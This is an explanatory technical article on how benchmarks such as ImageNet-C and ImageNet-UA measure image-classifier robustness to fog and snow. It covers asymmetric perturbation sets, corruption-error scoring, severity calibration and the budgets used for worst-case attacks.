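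Worse, the forward check becomes easier to pass as the fog thickens. Adding fog within a budget of 0.5 can change the clean picture by an L2 distance of up to 0.35. If the picture already contains fog of s = 3, the same budget changes it by at most 0.018, about a twentieth as much. Nearly white pictures hardly change when more white fog is added, so almost any classifier looks stable on them.

Blum and colleagues use the backward check to decide when to answer. Given a classifier h, they build a second classifier that labels z only if h gives the same label to every image in U⁻¹(z), and otherwise abstains. Because the original image is in U⁻¹(z), any label the second classifier returns matches the one h gives the original. Montasser and colleagues rely on the same fact in their work on transductive learning, where the learner sees a whole batch of unlabelled test images before labelling any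 of them. The second classifier's label may still be wrong, because h may mislabel the original too. If the real fog was thicker than ε, even the match is not guaranteed, because the original may lie outside the ball.

For snow, the backward ball can be very large. At severity 5, the ImageNet-C code turns 94 of the 256 grey levels pure white before it adds any flakes. Ten white pixels could therefore have come from about 5 × 10¹⁹ combinations of greys. Most of these would look like noise, but U⁻¹(z) includes them all, so a classifier that follows the rule strictly may abstain because of images that no camera would take. Excluding the implausible images would require a model of which photographs are likely, and the guarantee would then depend on that model.

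The two conditions are equivalent if they hold for every possible image, because both then cover every pair in which z is a corrupted version of x. This equivalence is of little use for an Lp ball, because small steps connect any two images, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label can meet the conditions everywhere. Idealised fog, by contrast, shrinks both pixels' gaps from white by the same factor, so the ratio of the gaps is 2 in the clean picture (0.8 to 0.4) and still 2 in the foggy one. A classifier that used only this ratio could distinguish many pictures and never change its answer because of fog, at least until rounding erased the gaps.

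### Images that share a corrupted version

Two clean images can become indistinguishable without either one turning into the other. Montasser and colleagues define the set of images that share a corrupted version with x as

U⁻¹(U)(x) = {x̃ : U(x) and U(x̃) have an image in common}.

To find its members, apply any allowed change to x, then ask which images could have produced the result.

In their example, U(x) is a ball of radius γ in a metric, and U⁻¹(U)(x) is the ball of radius 2γ. Every point x̃ in U⁻¹(U)(x) lies within 2γ of x by symmetry and the triangle inequality, because some z is within γ of both. The converse, that every point within 2γ of x is in U⁻¹(U)(x), requires a point midway between the two. Under an Lp distance, the average of two images is such a point. Some metric spaces have no midpoints. In a space with only two points, at distance 2, and with γ = 1, the points are within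 2γ of each other but their balls don't overlap.

For idealised fog of a fixed colour, the radius does not double. Suppose x becomes z with fog s₁, and x̃ becomes the same z with fog s₂, both at most ε. Then x and x̃ differ by fog of s₁ − s₂, which lies between −ε and ε. So U⁻¹(U)(x) is the union of the forward and backward balls of radius ε. With a metric, two images can each be perturbed towards the other until they match. Fog moves both towards white, so the clearer image needs more fog than the other, by the full difference between them.

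This set also determines how often the abstaining classifier returns a label. Blum and colleagues show that if h has one label throughout U⁻¹(U)(x), the abstaining classifier returns that label for every corrupted version of x. For an Lp ball, this requires h to keep the same label over twice the radius. For idealised fog, it requires h to keep the same label over the forward ball and over clearer pictures within the same budget.

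Snow never darkens a pixel, so it cannot turn the two-pixel picture a = (0.7, 0.9) into b = (0.9, 0.7), which would require the second pixel to fall from 0.9 to 0.7. It cannot turn b into a either, so the directed distance is infinite both ways. Yet severity 5 snow turns both pictures into (1, 1), wherever the flakes fall.

Suppose the darker pixel shows which way an arrow points, so that a means "left" and b means "right". A classifier has to give (1, 1) a single label, which will be wrong for either a or b. If the two pictures are equally common, no classifier can have a robust risk below 50% on them, regardless of its size or how much data it is trained on.

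Such a collision can also happen without the clipping in the benchmark code. *WeatherProof* (Gella, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an equation for falling snow in which each pixel is a weighted average of the scene and the flake. Where the flake is opaque and white, the scene has weight zero, so scene values of 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1.

Two papers extend this argument to whole datasets. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) treats each labelled example from two classes as a point in a graph, and joins two points from different classes if the sets of images reachable from them overlap. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (2023) extends the graph to groups of examples from several classes that all share a reachable image, and finds the lowest possible error by linear programming. The overlap condition is exactly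 membership of U⁻¹(U), so it applies to one-way corruptions without a metric.

Conflicts among a group of images can limit accuracy more than conflicts between pairs. If three equally common images from different classes conflict only in pairs, a classifier that answers at random can be right half the time on each. But if all three can turn into the same white picture, its average accuracy on them cannot exceed one third.

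Fog can cause collisions too if its pattern is unrestricted. At the lightest ImageNet setting, c = 1.5, the benchmark's formula turns a picture J into 0.4J + 0.6P, where P is the cloud pattern. If P could be any greyscale picture, we could take any two greyscale pictures J₁ and J₂ whose brightest pixel is 1 and cover the first with ⅔J₂ and the second with ⅔J₁. Both would become the same foggy picture, 0.4J₁ + 0.4J₂. The benchmark avoids this because its patterns look like clouds and not like other photographs, so the restriction on P matters as much as the limit on c.

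### Three attempts to restore symmetry

Making the distance symmetric by taking the larger of the two directed distances puts every image infinitely far from every other, as the first section showed. The ball around x then contains only x, so every classifier would count as perfectly robust, even one that fails in the lightest mist. Adding or averaging the two distances has the same effect.

Taking the smaller of the two distances gives a ball that is the union of the forward and backward balls. For idealised fog, this is the same distance we got in the previous section by allowing dehazing. The ball around a clean photograph then includes pictures clearer than the photograph. This is often harmless, because few classifiers do worse when a picture becomes clearer. But a classifier that failed on one of these clearer pictures would count as fragile because of a change that fog cannot cause.

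The smaller distance satisfies the triangle inequality for idealised fog, but not for snow. In the arrow example, a and b are each a finite distance from the white picture, but infinitely far from each other. Allowing chains of steps, as in the previous section, would restore the inequality, but it would also connect any two pictures that snow can turn completely white, because a chain could go forward from one picture to white and then backward to the other. With a large enough budget, all such pictures would be in the same ball, whatever they showed.

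A more drastic option is to give up the centre. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, do this for foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs then use the embedding to classify the image or estimate depth. For an image x and a corruption P with settings k, they measure

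R = ½ · max over k₁, k₂ of ‖f(P(x, k₁)) − f(P(x, k₂))‖₂,

where f(·) is the embedding, scaled to length 1. This is half the largest gap between any two versions of the image, so 0 means that all versions have the same embedding. One of the settings returns x unchanged, so the original is among the versions compared. They also use an equivalent measure based on angles, which equals R².

The usual centred measure is r, the greatest distance from the original's embedding to that of any other version. The largest gap between any two versions is at least r, because the original is one of the versions, and at most 2r, by the triangle inequality for embeddings. Using the largest gap instead of r therefore changes the result by at most a factor of two. If we compare labels instead of embeddings, it makes no difference, because any two versions have the same label exactly when every version has the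 original's label. But if we left the original out of the comparison, a classifier could pass by giving all the foggy versions the same wrong label.

The perturbation set is also still one-sided. The formula compares outputs symmetrically, treating k₁ and k₂ alike, but it generates every version from x. If x were a hazy photograph, every version would be hazier.

Liu and colleagues prefer a third measure, the radius of the smallest ball that encloses all the embeddings. They want embeddings that cancel out to get the worst possible score, 1. When three embeddings cancel out because they are spread evenly around a circle, the enclosing ball has radius 1, but the angle measure gives only 0.75. The choice hardly matters in practice. Across nine corruptions, two datasets and two classifiers, the correlation between the average loss of accuracy and the robustness measure was between 0.89 and 0.94,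 and switching from angles to the enclosing ball changed it by at most 0.01.

The study covers six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families. Its corruptions include fog but not snow, with fog densities from 0.5 to 2.5, and the measurements use five equally spaced settings. The effect of fog on average accuracy was small:

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy on originals | Average in fog | Lowest average among the nine corruptions |
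|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 68.4% | 66.0% | 59.0% (glass blur) |
| ImageNet, DINO v2 | 86.6% | 86.1% | 82.2% (defocus blur) |
| Food101, CLIP | 92.0% | 88.3% | 79.3% (frost) |
| Food101, DINO v2 | 94.1% | 90.9% | 85.0% (frost) |

These are averages over settings, so they do not show how many images kept the right label at every setting. A small gap between embeddings also does not guarantee a useful model. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model only to bring the embeddings of original and JPEG-compressed images together, the enclosing radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.16%. When they added a term to keep the embeddings of the originals close to their old values, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

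### When the clean photograph is already hazy

So far, every forward ball has started from a clean image. In practice, "clean" usually means that no corruption has been added to the photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich add their corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, so any haze already in those photographs counts as zero fog.

Even under an explicit definition of fog, air can be quite hazy without counting as foggy. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2019) uses the same one-kilometre limit on visibility as the fog simulation in the previous section, so air with a visibility of 1.5 kilometres does not count as foggy. Its scattering coefficient is 0.002 per metre, so a house 200 metres away keeps 67% of its contrast and a hill two kilometres away keeps less than 2%. Adding the lightest fog that meets the definition to this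 air reduces visibility to about 600 metres, whereas the same fog in perfectly clear air would reduce it to one kilometre.

The triangle inequality lets a robustness guarantee carry over from a clear image to a foggy one, but not from the foggy one to the clear one. Suppose a photograph x already contains an amount h of fog, and x₀ is the unseen clear version. Any image that can be reached from x within distance ε can be reached from x₀ within distance h + ε. So if the label stays the same throughout the forward ball of radius h + ε around x₀, it also stays the same throughout the forward ball of radius ε around x. A guarantee for x does not extend to x₀, because the forward ball around x contains neither x₀ nor the images with lighter fog between them. With a metric, it would extend to x₀ as long as its radius was larger than the distance between the two images.

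A hazy starting point is therefore acceptable if the claim is only about adding fog to that photograph. It is misleading if someone reads the budget as the total amount of fog, or compares two datasets whose photographs were already unequally hazy. Estimating the existing fog could help. Dai and colleagues trained a fog density estimator on synthetic images and used it to rank real photographs by fog density. They also developed a method for adding fog to real foggy photographs without knowing the depth of the scene, which treats a foggy photograph as the start of a forward ball.

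Training data raises a similar problem. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that huge web-scraped image collections already contain common corruptions such as blur and JPEG artefacts. A good score on a corruption benchmark may mean only that the model was trained on images with the same corruption. This weakens the assumption that training images are clean and test images are corrupted, though it doesn't change the ball around a test image.

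### Evidence from pairs of photographs

Photographs of the same place in clear and bad weather provide real examples of x and z. Gella and colleagues built the WeatherProof dataset, about 174,000 images, from such pairs. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as sky, tree, road and so on. The score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. The two images in a pair show nearly the same scene and share one set of labels, so we can reasonably attribute a difference in score to the weather.

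Gella and colleagues fine-tuned InternImage, a large vision network, only on bad-weather images, but it still scored higher on clear images (52.96) than on the paired bad-weather images (43.32). ConvNeXt, another network trained the same way, scored 48.04 and 40.07. These results give some support to the view that adding clearer images to a ball demands less of a network than adding foggier ones, although they come from only two networks. InternImage's score for sky fell from 77.17 in clear weather to 36.45 in bad weather, while its score for buildings rose slightly, from 63.69 to 64.84.

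Training only on clear images does not close the gap. In *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026), a system trained on WeatherProof's clear images scored 0.69 out of 1, and adding the degraded images to the training data raised the score to 0.79.

Each pair contains only one member of U(x) and one of U⁻¹(z), so a good score on pairs cannot establish that a label is constant over either ball. But pairs can show that a corrupted image has more than one plausible original. The best evidence comes from *ACDC* (2021), for which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool drove the same Swiss routes in normal and adverse conditions and matched the frames by GPS. These pairs match less closely than those in the WeatherProof dataset. *WeatherProof* (2024), a later paper on that dataset, notes that the scene itself differs between the two photographs in an ACDC pair.

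For the ACDC dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues had professional annotators label 4,006 photographs taken in fog, snow, rain or darkness. The annotators first worked from the adverse photograph alone and left blank any pixel they could not assign to one class with certainty. They then used the matching clear photograph and the original video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. The adverse photograph alone had not been enough to label the pixels that changed, even though the annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours on each image. ACDC marks these pixels as "invalid" but keeps their labels, and one of its scores rewards a network for reporting low confidence on them. This is a softer version of Blum and colleagues' rule, under which a classifier abstains when the possible originals have different labels.

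## How do corruption benchmarks measure robustness without a distance?

The conditions in the previous section cover every image in a forward or backward ball, but researchers who test classifiers on fog and snow usually check much less. They corrupt a set of test photographs in a fixed list of ways and count how often the classifier still gives the right label. The result is an average, which they can compute without defining a ball.

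### How ImageNet-C works

The fifteen corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose for ImageNet-C fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

With five severities each, they give 75 corrupted copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. CIFAR-10-C does the same with the CIFAR-10 test images.

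Hendrycks and Dietterich generated the random parts, such as the shape of each cloud, in advance and published the finished images. The benchmark's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend these files over rerunning the code, because they make the test repeatable. Every classifier therefore gets the same clouds and snowflakes. Researchers are supposed to keep the fifteen corruption types out of their training data, but can tune their methods on four extra types.

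The quantity behind the benchmark is

E over c in C [ P over (x, y) ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

Here c is a corruption drawn at random from a collection C, and x is an image with correct label y. The inner part is the classifier's accuracy on images corrupted by c, and the outer part averages this over corruptions to give average-case accuracy. The robust risk in the first section is stricter because an image counts as a failure if even one allowed change is harmful.

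The probabilities in C are meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world. In practice, every type and severity appears equally often, so the heaviest fog makes up as much of the test as the lightest.

### From 75 error rates to one score

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier with AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. For one corruption type, let E₁ to E₅ be the classifier's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

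CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

Suppose a classifier mislabels 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 60% of foggy images at the five severities, and AlexNet mislabels 55%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 85%. The sums are 210 and 350, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 210/350, or 60%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors for all fifteen corruption types. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

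In the original 2019 results, ResNet-50 had corruption errors of 78% for snow, 66% for fog and 57% for brightness, and an mCE of 76.7%. These figures are relative to AlexNet's errors, so they don't show whether snow or fog was harder for ResNet-50. If AlexNet failed on 70% of snowy images and 90% of foggy ones, ResNet-50 would fail on about 55% and 59%, so fog would be harder despite its lower corruption error.

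Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do in place of AlexNet, but the choice can change which classifier scores better. Suppose classifier A mislabels 20% of brightened images and 60% of snowy ones, while classifier B mislabels 30% and 48%. B has the lower plain average, 39% against 40%. If the baseline's error rates are 40% and 80%, dividing by them before averaging puts A ahead, with 62.5% against 67.5%.

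A network can also have a low mCE just because it is accurate on clean images. Relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's clean error rate before dividing. ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105.0%, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes overall.

### What the average leaves out

These formulas don't measure how far c(x) is from x. Symmetry is therefore irrelevant, and an irreversible corruption causes no difficulty. The triangle inequality is also irrelevant, because the benchmark applies one corruption once to each photograph. The severity numbers don't affect the score either, because corruption error adds up five error rates, and the sum stays the same if we shuffle the labels 1 to 5.

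But we learn almost nothing about the worst fog. Suppose that for every photograph, at every severity, 1% of the possible clouds would make the classifier fail. Its average-case accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because every photograph has some cloud that makes it fail. The probability that none of the five saved clouds for a given photograph is harmful is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

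Average accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over the same set of changes, since an image that is labeled correctly after every change is also labeled correctly after a random one. It gives only a loose lower bound, even for the five saved versions of each photograph. If a classifier's error rates in fog are 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 15%, the share of photographs that it labels correctly at all five severities could be anywhere from 50% to 85%. It is 85% if the errors overlap as much as possible and 50% if no photograph is mislabeled more than once. Anyone with the saved files can count the exact share, but the standard score does not report it. Finding the worst fog among all possible clouds requires a search, which ImageNet-UA uses, as the next section describes.

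Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which comes closer to measuring change along a path. It contains short sequences of slightly altered images, including snow sequences in which each frame alters the one before. The score counts how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames. This count is the same if we play the sequence backwards, so the measure is symmetric even though adding snow is a one-way change.

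### Severity is an order, not a unit

A corruption at severity 4 is not necessarily twice as strong as it is at severity 2, and snow and fog at severity 3 are not necessarily equally strong.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each ImageNet-C setting changes photographs from COCO, a collection for testing object detectors. One of its measures is PSNR, a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB) on which a drop of 10 dB means ten times the mean squared difference between two images. Kireev and colleagues made similar measurements for CIFAR-10-C with L2 distance and LPIPS, the learned measure of visual similarity from the first section.

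| Measure | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, PSNR (COCO) | 15.30 | 11.27 | 11.20 | 9.57 | 8.47 |
| Fog, PSNR (COCO) | 13.94 | 12.92 | 12.29 | 12.18 | 11.78 |
| Frost, PSNR (COCO) | 12.36 | 10.56 | 9.71 | 10.35 | 9.81 |
| Snow, L2 (CIFAR-10-C) | 2.92 | 5.83 | 6.60 | 9.10 | 12.17 |
| Fog, L2 (CIFAR-10-C) | 2.81 | 5.54 | 7.18 | 8.45 | 10.20 |
| Snow, LPIPS (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.227 |
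| Fog, LPIPS (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.147 | 0.215 | 0.332 |

For snow on COCO, going from severity 1 to 2 multiplies the mean squared difference by about 2.5, but going from 2 to 3 raises it by less than 2%. Fog barely changes between severities 3 and 4. The constants in the second section explain both small steps. Frost changes pixels most at severity 3, so its severity levels are not even in order of pixel change.

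At severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, snow changes images more than fog by L2 distance but less by LPIPS. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks a standard network's error rate better than L2 does for every group of corruptions except noise. They also point out that fog and brightness have similar L2 distances, but fog reduces accuracy far more.

*AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, includes smoke haze and dust haze that leave almost the same contrast at every severity. Yet the detector YOLOv11 found 39.1% of people in one kind of haze and only 5.8% in the other. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) reports that a traffic-sign classifier trained with AugMix, a method that mixes altered copies of the training images, was about 55% accurate in snow and 29.7% accurate in rain, both at severity 5.

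*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) sensibly concludes that severities can be compared within a corruption type but not across types. Frost shows that even comparisons within a type need checking.

### Does accuracy fall steadily in heavier snow?

On average, performance gets worse as snow gets heavier. *CrowdCC* (2026) tests crowd-counting networks on 23 corruptions, including snow, at three severities. The average counting error rose with severity for all 23, but not necessarily for every image or network.

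*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports similar evidence from ImageNet-C itself. It studies conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The share of snowy images whose set contained the correct label fell from 49.4% at severity 3 to 26.2% at severity 5. For brightness, it fell only from 84.1% to 74.6%. These figures are not accuracies, and two severities are too few to tell whether the decline is steady.

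A classifier's performance on a single photograph need not decline steadily as severity increases. The snow code draws new flakes at each severity, so a flake may cover a bird's head at severity 2 and miss it at severity 3. A correct answer at severity 5 therefore does not imply a correct answer at severity 1. With physical fog, we could look for the density at which the label first changes. We can't do the same with the five snow images, because each snowfall is drawn separately instead of adding to the one before.

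### How designers choose the levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". Later designers have used more explicit rules:

- *AegisBench* requires a measurable image statistic, such as contrast, to move in one direction as severity rises. Its designers checked this on the average of 20 images, and eight of the nine corruptions passed directly.
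- For its own sensor corruptions, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* set the levels with measures of image similarity before testing any model, and kept severity 5 mild enough for accuracy to stay above chance.
- *LAION-C* sets its hardest level where either people or a particular vision network can do no better than guess.

Tuning severity to accuracy gives a test that separates good models from bad ones, but it also makes severity depend on the people or models tested during tuning. Zhuo and colleagues follow RoboBEV, a driving benchmark whose three severity levels avoid excessive drops in performance. This is reasonable for comparing driving systems, but the benchmark cannot measure how often real snow is heavy enough to make them fail. *AegisBench* does not claim that its severities correspond to real incidents.

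Some researchers drop severity levels from an existing benchmark. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object completely. In the same study, Gaussian noise noticeably reduced the accuracy of the vision model CLIP from severity 3, and shot noise only from severity 4.

### A distance between training and test corruptions

Distances are useful in corruption benchmarking for comparing kinds of change rather than individual images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked why data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) works so well on ImageNet-C. They suspected that the training alterations simply looked like the test corruptions.

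To test this, they represented each change t by the average shift it causes in a network's internal features:

F(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)],

where φ(x) is the activity of the network's last hidden layer. They then defined the Minimal Sample Distance from an augmentation scheme A to a corruption C as

d(A → C) = min over a in A of ‖F(a) − average over c in C of F(c)‖₂.

The measure is how close the nearest of many augmentations drawn from the scheme comes to the average version of the corruption. The minimum makes sense because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise's share of the mixture was almost zero.

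Mintun and colleagues note that their distance is asymmetric. It also breaks the triangle inequality, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let P contain one change with feature 0, let Q contain two equally likely changes with features −10 and 10, and let R contain one change with feature 10. The average of Q is 0, so d(P → Q) = 0. One member of Q matches R exactly, so d(Q → R) = 0. But d(P → R) = 10, which is more than the sum of those two distances. The distance is also asymmetric in this example, since d(R → Q) = 10 while d(Q → R) = 0. The asymmetry comes from comparing the nearest member of one family with the average of the other, and is unrelated to whether fog can be undone.

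The measure still predicts errors quite well. Mintun and colleagues built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic operations and trained networks with them on CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. The correlation was poor for brightness, and for fog the distance failed to predict the error of AutoAugment, a widely used scheme.

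They then built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten whose average features lay furthest from ImageNet-C, and chose severities that gave an ordinarily trained network about the same average error as before. The ten include sparkles, checkerboards and several kinds of noise, but no fog or snow. These are plain error rates for ResNet-50, without division by AlexNet's:

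| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian cut the error by 8.8 percentage points on the old benchmark and by 1.1 on the new one. Five other networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder. The remaining gains depended on two of the corruptions, blue noise and the checkerboard. Without them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard training.

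An average over corruptions predicts robustness to other corruptions only as well as the listed ones represent them. Mintun and colleagues compare the fifteen corruption types to a test set of fifteen examples, which is tiny by machine learning standards.

### Current scores and newer tests

The 2019 scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an ImageNet-C mCE of 53.6% for ConvNeXt-base, a larger and more recent network trained with modern methods. The paper's method identifies the parts of a network whose output changes least under corruption and makes varied copies of them during training. It lowered ConvNeXt-base's mCE to 50.7% and ResNet-50's from 76.7% to 72.4%.

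The old leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms also lists an mCE of 53.6%, for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The two networks have the same score on ImageNet-C, but probably not on other benchmarks. In the table above, DeepAugment with AugMix did much worse on ImageNet-C-bar, while ConvNeXt-base had an mCE of 53.1% there, slightly better than on ImageNet-C.

Yang and colleagues' results show the same problem on a smaller scale. They tested their method on eight networks, four standard and four trained with augmentation or regularisation. It improved the ImageNet-C score for all eight but made the ImageNet-C-bar score slightly worse for four. With AugMix, for example, the mCE fell from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8% to 75.4% on ImageNet-C-bar.

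*LAION-C* replaces familiar corruptions with six artificial ones, such as rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. It tested 58 models and 19 people on images from 16 broad categories. The best models did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. On the other three corruptions, people and models did about equally well, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion.

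The designers also checked whether the corruptions had destroyed the information needed for an answer. They fine-tuned a large vision network on the six corruptions, which raised its accuracy on stickers from 24.6% to 67.4% and on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%, so the images still held enough information for at least that accuracy. This check matters for one-way corruptions such as snow, where an ordinary score can be low either because the classifier missed surviving information or because the corruption left none.

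### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Driving researchers care about real fog, and their simulations have become more physically realistic. Zhuo and colleagues test networks that combine images from a car's cameras into an overhead map. Their fog uses the scattering model from the second section, and their tests also include snow, darkness, camera failure and three adversarial attacks. *CrowdCC* simulates snow by placing flakes in layers at different depths so that they hide parts of the scene. ImageNet-3DCC, one of the datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, uses scene geometry to generate fog.

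Adding depth does not seem to change which networks do best. Yang and colleagues give scores for four standard networks on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC:

| Network | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-3DCC mCE |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| VGG19 | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.2% |
| WideResNet-50 | 71.7% | 68.9% |

The order is the same, but both benchmarks are simulations, and the scores average over many corruptions besides fog.

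Evidence is mixed on whether robustness to synthetic corruptions extends to real photographs. Kireev and colleagues cite one study in which gains on synthetic changes did not necessarily carry over to real ones, and another in which training against synthetic blur helped with real blur. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both can be right, since the studies used different corruptions and a synthetic corruption should predict performance on a real one when the two affect images similarly.

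By that reasoning, ImageNet-C may be a poor test of how a classifier performs on real foggy roads, because its simulated fog does not vary with depth. The score could understate robustness for near objects and overstate it for far ones, even if the two errors cancelled out in the average.

Paired photographs such as those in the WeatherProof dataset allow a more direct test. We could add synthetic fog, rain or snow to the clear image of each pair and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss in real weather, for the same scene and labels. Repeating this for many networks would show whether those that lose least accuracy in synthetic weather also lose least in real weather. We should test fog and snow separately, since a combined average could hide a simulation that works for one and fails for the other.

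## How do worst-case benchmarks set a limit on snow and fog?

A worst-case benchmark searches for the snow or fog that most harms a classifier's performance, so it must limit which snow and fog it can try. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, limits the settings of the program that draws the weather rather than the change to the image. Kang, Sun and colleagues published the first version in 2019, and a larger group including both of them rebuilt it in 2023.

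The budget ε is the largest permitted norm of the settings δ, as with the Glitch and Prison attacks described earlier. For Snow, these settings include the brightness of each flake. The 2023 version uses the L2 norm for Snow and the L∞ norm for Fog.

The attack searches the permitted settings by starting from a random δ and calculating how a small change to each number in it would affect the classifier's error. It then changes every number in the direction that increases the error and, if δ exceeds the limit, moves it back to the nearest permitted value. On ImageNet, the attack repeats these steps 100 times for Snow and 80 times for Fog. The search is approximate, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

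### How the attacks draw snow and fog

Snow starts from a grid that is mostly zeros, and a filter spreads each non-zero entry into a flake. The 2023 attack adjusts the brightness of each flake. The 2019 attack also adjusted the flakes' direction, and its flakes fell at several angles, whereas all the flakes in a given ImageNet-C picture fall at the same angle.

The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, as ImageNet-C does. It optimises the algorithm's parameters instead of choosing them at random, so it can place dense patches of fog where they are most likely to cause a misclassification.

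The permitted values of δ form a symmetric ball, but the images they produce do not. Suppose a toy generator adds one flake of brightness 0.3 to each of two pixels, and δ can raise or lower each flake's brightness by up to 0.1. The permitted δ fill a square centred on zero, so the opposite of any permitted δ is also permitted. But every permitted δ brightens both pixels by 0.2 to 0.4. With δ = 0, the picture (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.5, 0.9), and no permitted δ turns it back, because a negative δ only makes the flake fainter.

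We can still use the norm to compare two snowfalls over the same photograph. The distance ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ between their settings is a metric, so it is the same in both directions. But it measures how much the settings differ, not how far either snowy picture is from the clean one.

### What ε measures

In 2019, the largest budget on ImageNet was 8,192 for Fog and 8 for Snow. In 2023, after the designers had changed how the attacks work, it was 0.7 for Fog and 25 for Snow. We cannot tell from these numbers whether the fog is heavier than the snow, or whether either attack became stronger between versions, because each budget ε is measured in the units of its own generator.

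The 2019 designers therefore calibrated the budgets by how much each attack lowers the accuracy of a classifier trained to resist it. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images that are recomputed as the network changes. The adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy the designers achieved against attack A at budget ε by adversarial training on A, where the training budget could differ from ε. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class.

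For each attack, the lowest budget was the largest ε that kept an adversarially trained network's accuracy within three percentage points of the 87% an ordinary network scores on clean images. The highest was the smallest ε that either pushed the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produced images that confuse people. The researchers tried budgets between these limits, doubling ε each time, and kept the six whose ATA values were closest to those of the L∞ attack.

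| L∞ budget (pixel levels out of 255) | L∞ ATA | Fog budget | Fog ATA | Snow budget | Snow ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 128 | 85.8% | 0.0625 | 84.0% |
| 2 | 82.1% | 256 | 83.8% | 0.125 | 81.1% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 512 | 79.0% | 0.25 | 77.7% |
| 8 | 66.9% | 2,048 | 68.4% | 2 | 65.6% |
| 16 | 40.1% | 4,096 | 67.9% | 4 | 59.5% |
| 32 | 12.9% | 8,192 | 64.7% | 8 | 41.2% |

By this measure, L∞ at 8, Fog at 2,048 and Snow at 2 are about equally strong. This match does not hold at the top of the range. A trained network still gets 64.7% of images right at the largest fog budget, far above the 25% cut-off, so people's confusion probably set the limit for Fog.

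Testing an attack at only one budget can mislead. The designers took a network trained on L2 attacks and tested it against Elastic, which warps the image. The network seemed to resist warping at small budgets but failed at large ones. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which tested 32 attacks of five types, also concludes that it is necessary to test a wide range of perturbation sizes.

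The score for one attack, called UAR, combines all six budgets:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six ATA values).

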